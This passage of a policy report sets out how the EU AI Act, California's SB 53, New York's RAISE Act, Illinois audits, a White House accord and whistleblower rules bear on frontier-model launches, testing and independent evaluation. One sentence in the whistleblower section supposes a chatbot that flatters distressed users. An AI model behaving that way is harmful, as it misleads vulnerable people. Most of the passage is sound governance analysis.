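The EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

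The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest legal powers over a launch in any of these laws. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so officials are more likely to act against a model already in use.

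The Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it must send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it launches a model. If the report isn't ready, the company can send an interim version by launch and the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) later.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In its public summary of how it follows the Code, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

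The Code's division of responsibility resembles the three lines model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. A company has to assign each of these, but the Code doesn't require one named person to approve a launch.

METR's template, which is an example and not a recommendation, also calls for quick tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving new teams access to a model or giving the model new tools. Staff could tell from this list whether they had missed a test. OpenAI, by contrast, says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model.

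OpenAI also commits to updating its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident. The model can stay on the market during the update. The update would still help regulators notice that the original approval no longer holds, and they can order changes.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. When they launch a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or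 within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

SB 53 affects the handover mainly by legally requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish. It doesn't prescribe a test, an outside audit or a named approver. The requirement to follow published frameworks makes companies' promises more reliable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so OpenAI might not break the law if it ignored the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt at Critical.

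California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 18 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $900 million. In California, the threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

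An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

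Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could show whether a company did what it promised in its framework, which outsiders can rarely tell from public documents. Its usefulness will depend on who appoints the auditors and whether they can see internal records such as the SAG's advice. An audit of the past year would not delay a particular launch, but a company might take more care if it knew its records would be reviewed later.

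### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Anthropic says it pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

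A company that broke the voluntary accord would face no legal penalty. The accord may still have had some effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under it. But "independent assessment" can mean either METR's position at Anthropic or a six-week review with a fixed scope. thezvi thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord while falling short of Altman's earlier pledge.

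### Protection for staff who report concerns

Assessors, auditors and regulators depend on employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 bars employers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors.

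The quarterly report lets directors hear about a serious concern that the chief executive has left out, but it is too slow for a warning raised a few days before a launch. The protection also has a high threshold, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who thought a chatbot flattered distressed users would probably have to rely on other employment laws.

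Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers reports within the company and to authorities, as well as public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

Neither law was written with embedded assessors in mind. According to thezvi, who takes no position on whether the firings were justified, OpenAI apparently fired the three employees over how they shared information during outside work on safety. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee may be safer taking a concern to the attorney general than to an embedded assessor. A company could correct this in its agreements by promising not to punish anyone who speaks honestly to an assessor about safety, and by allowing those conversations to take place in private.
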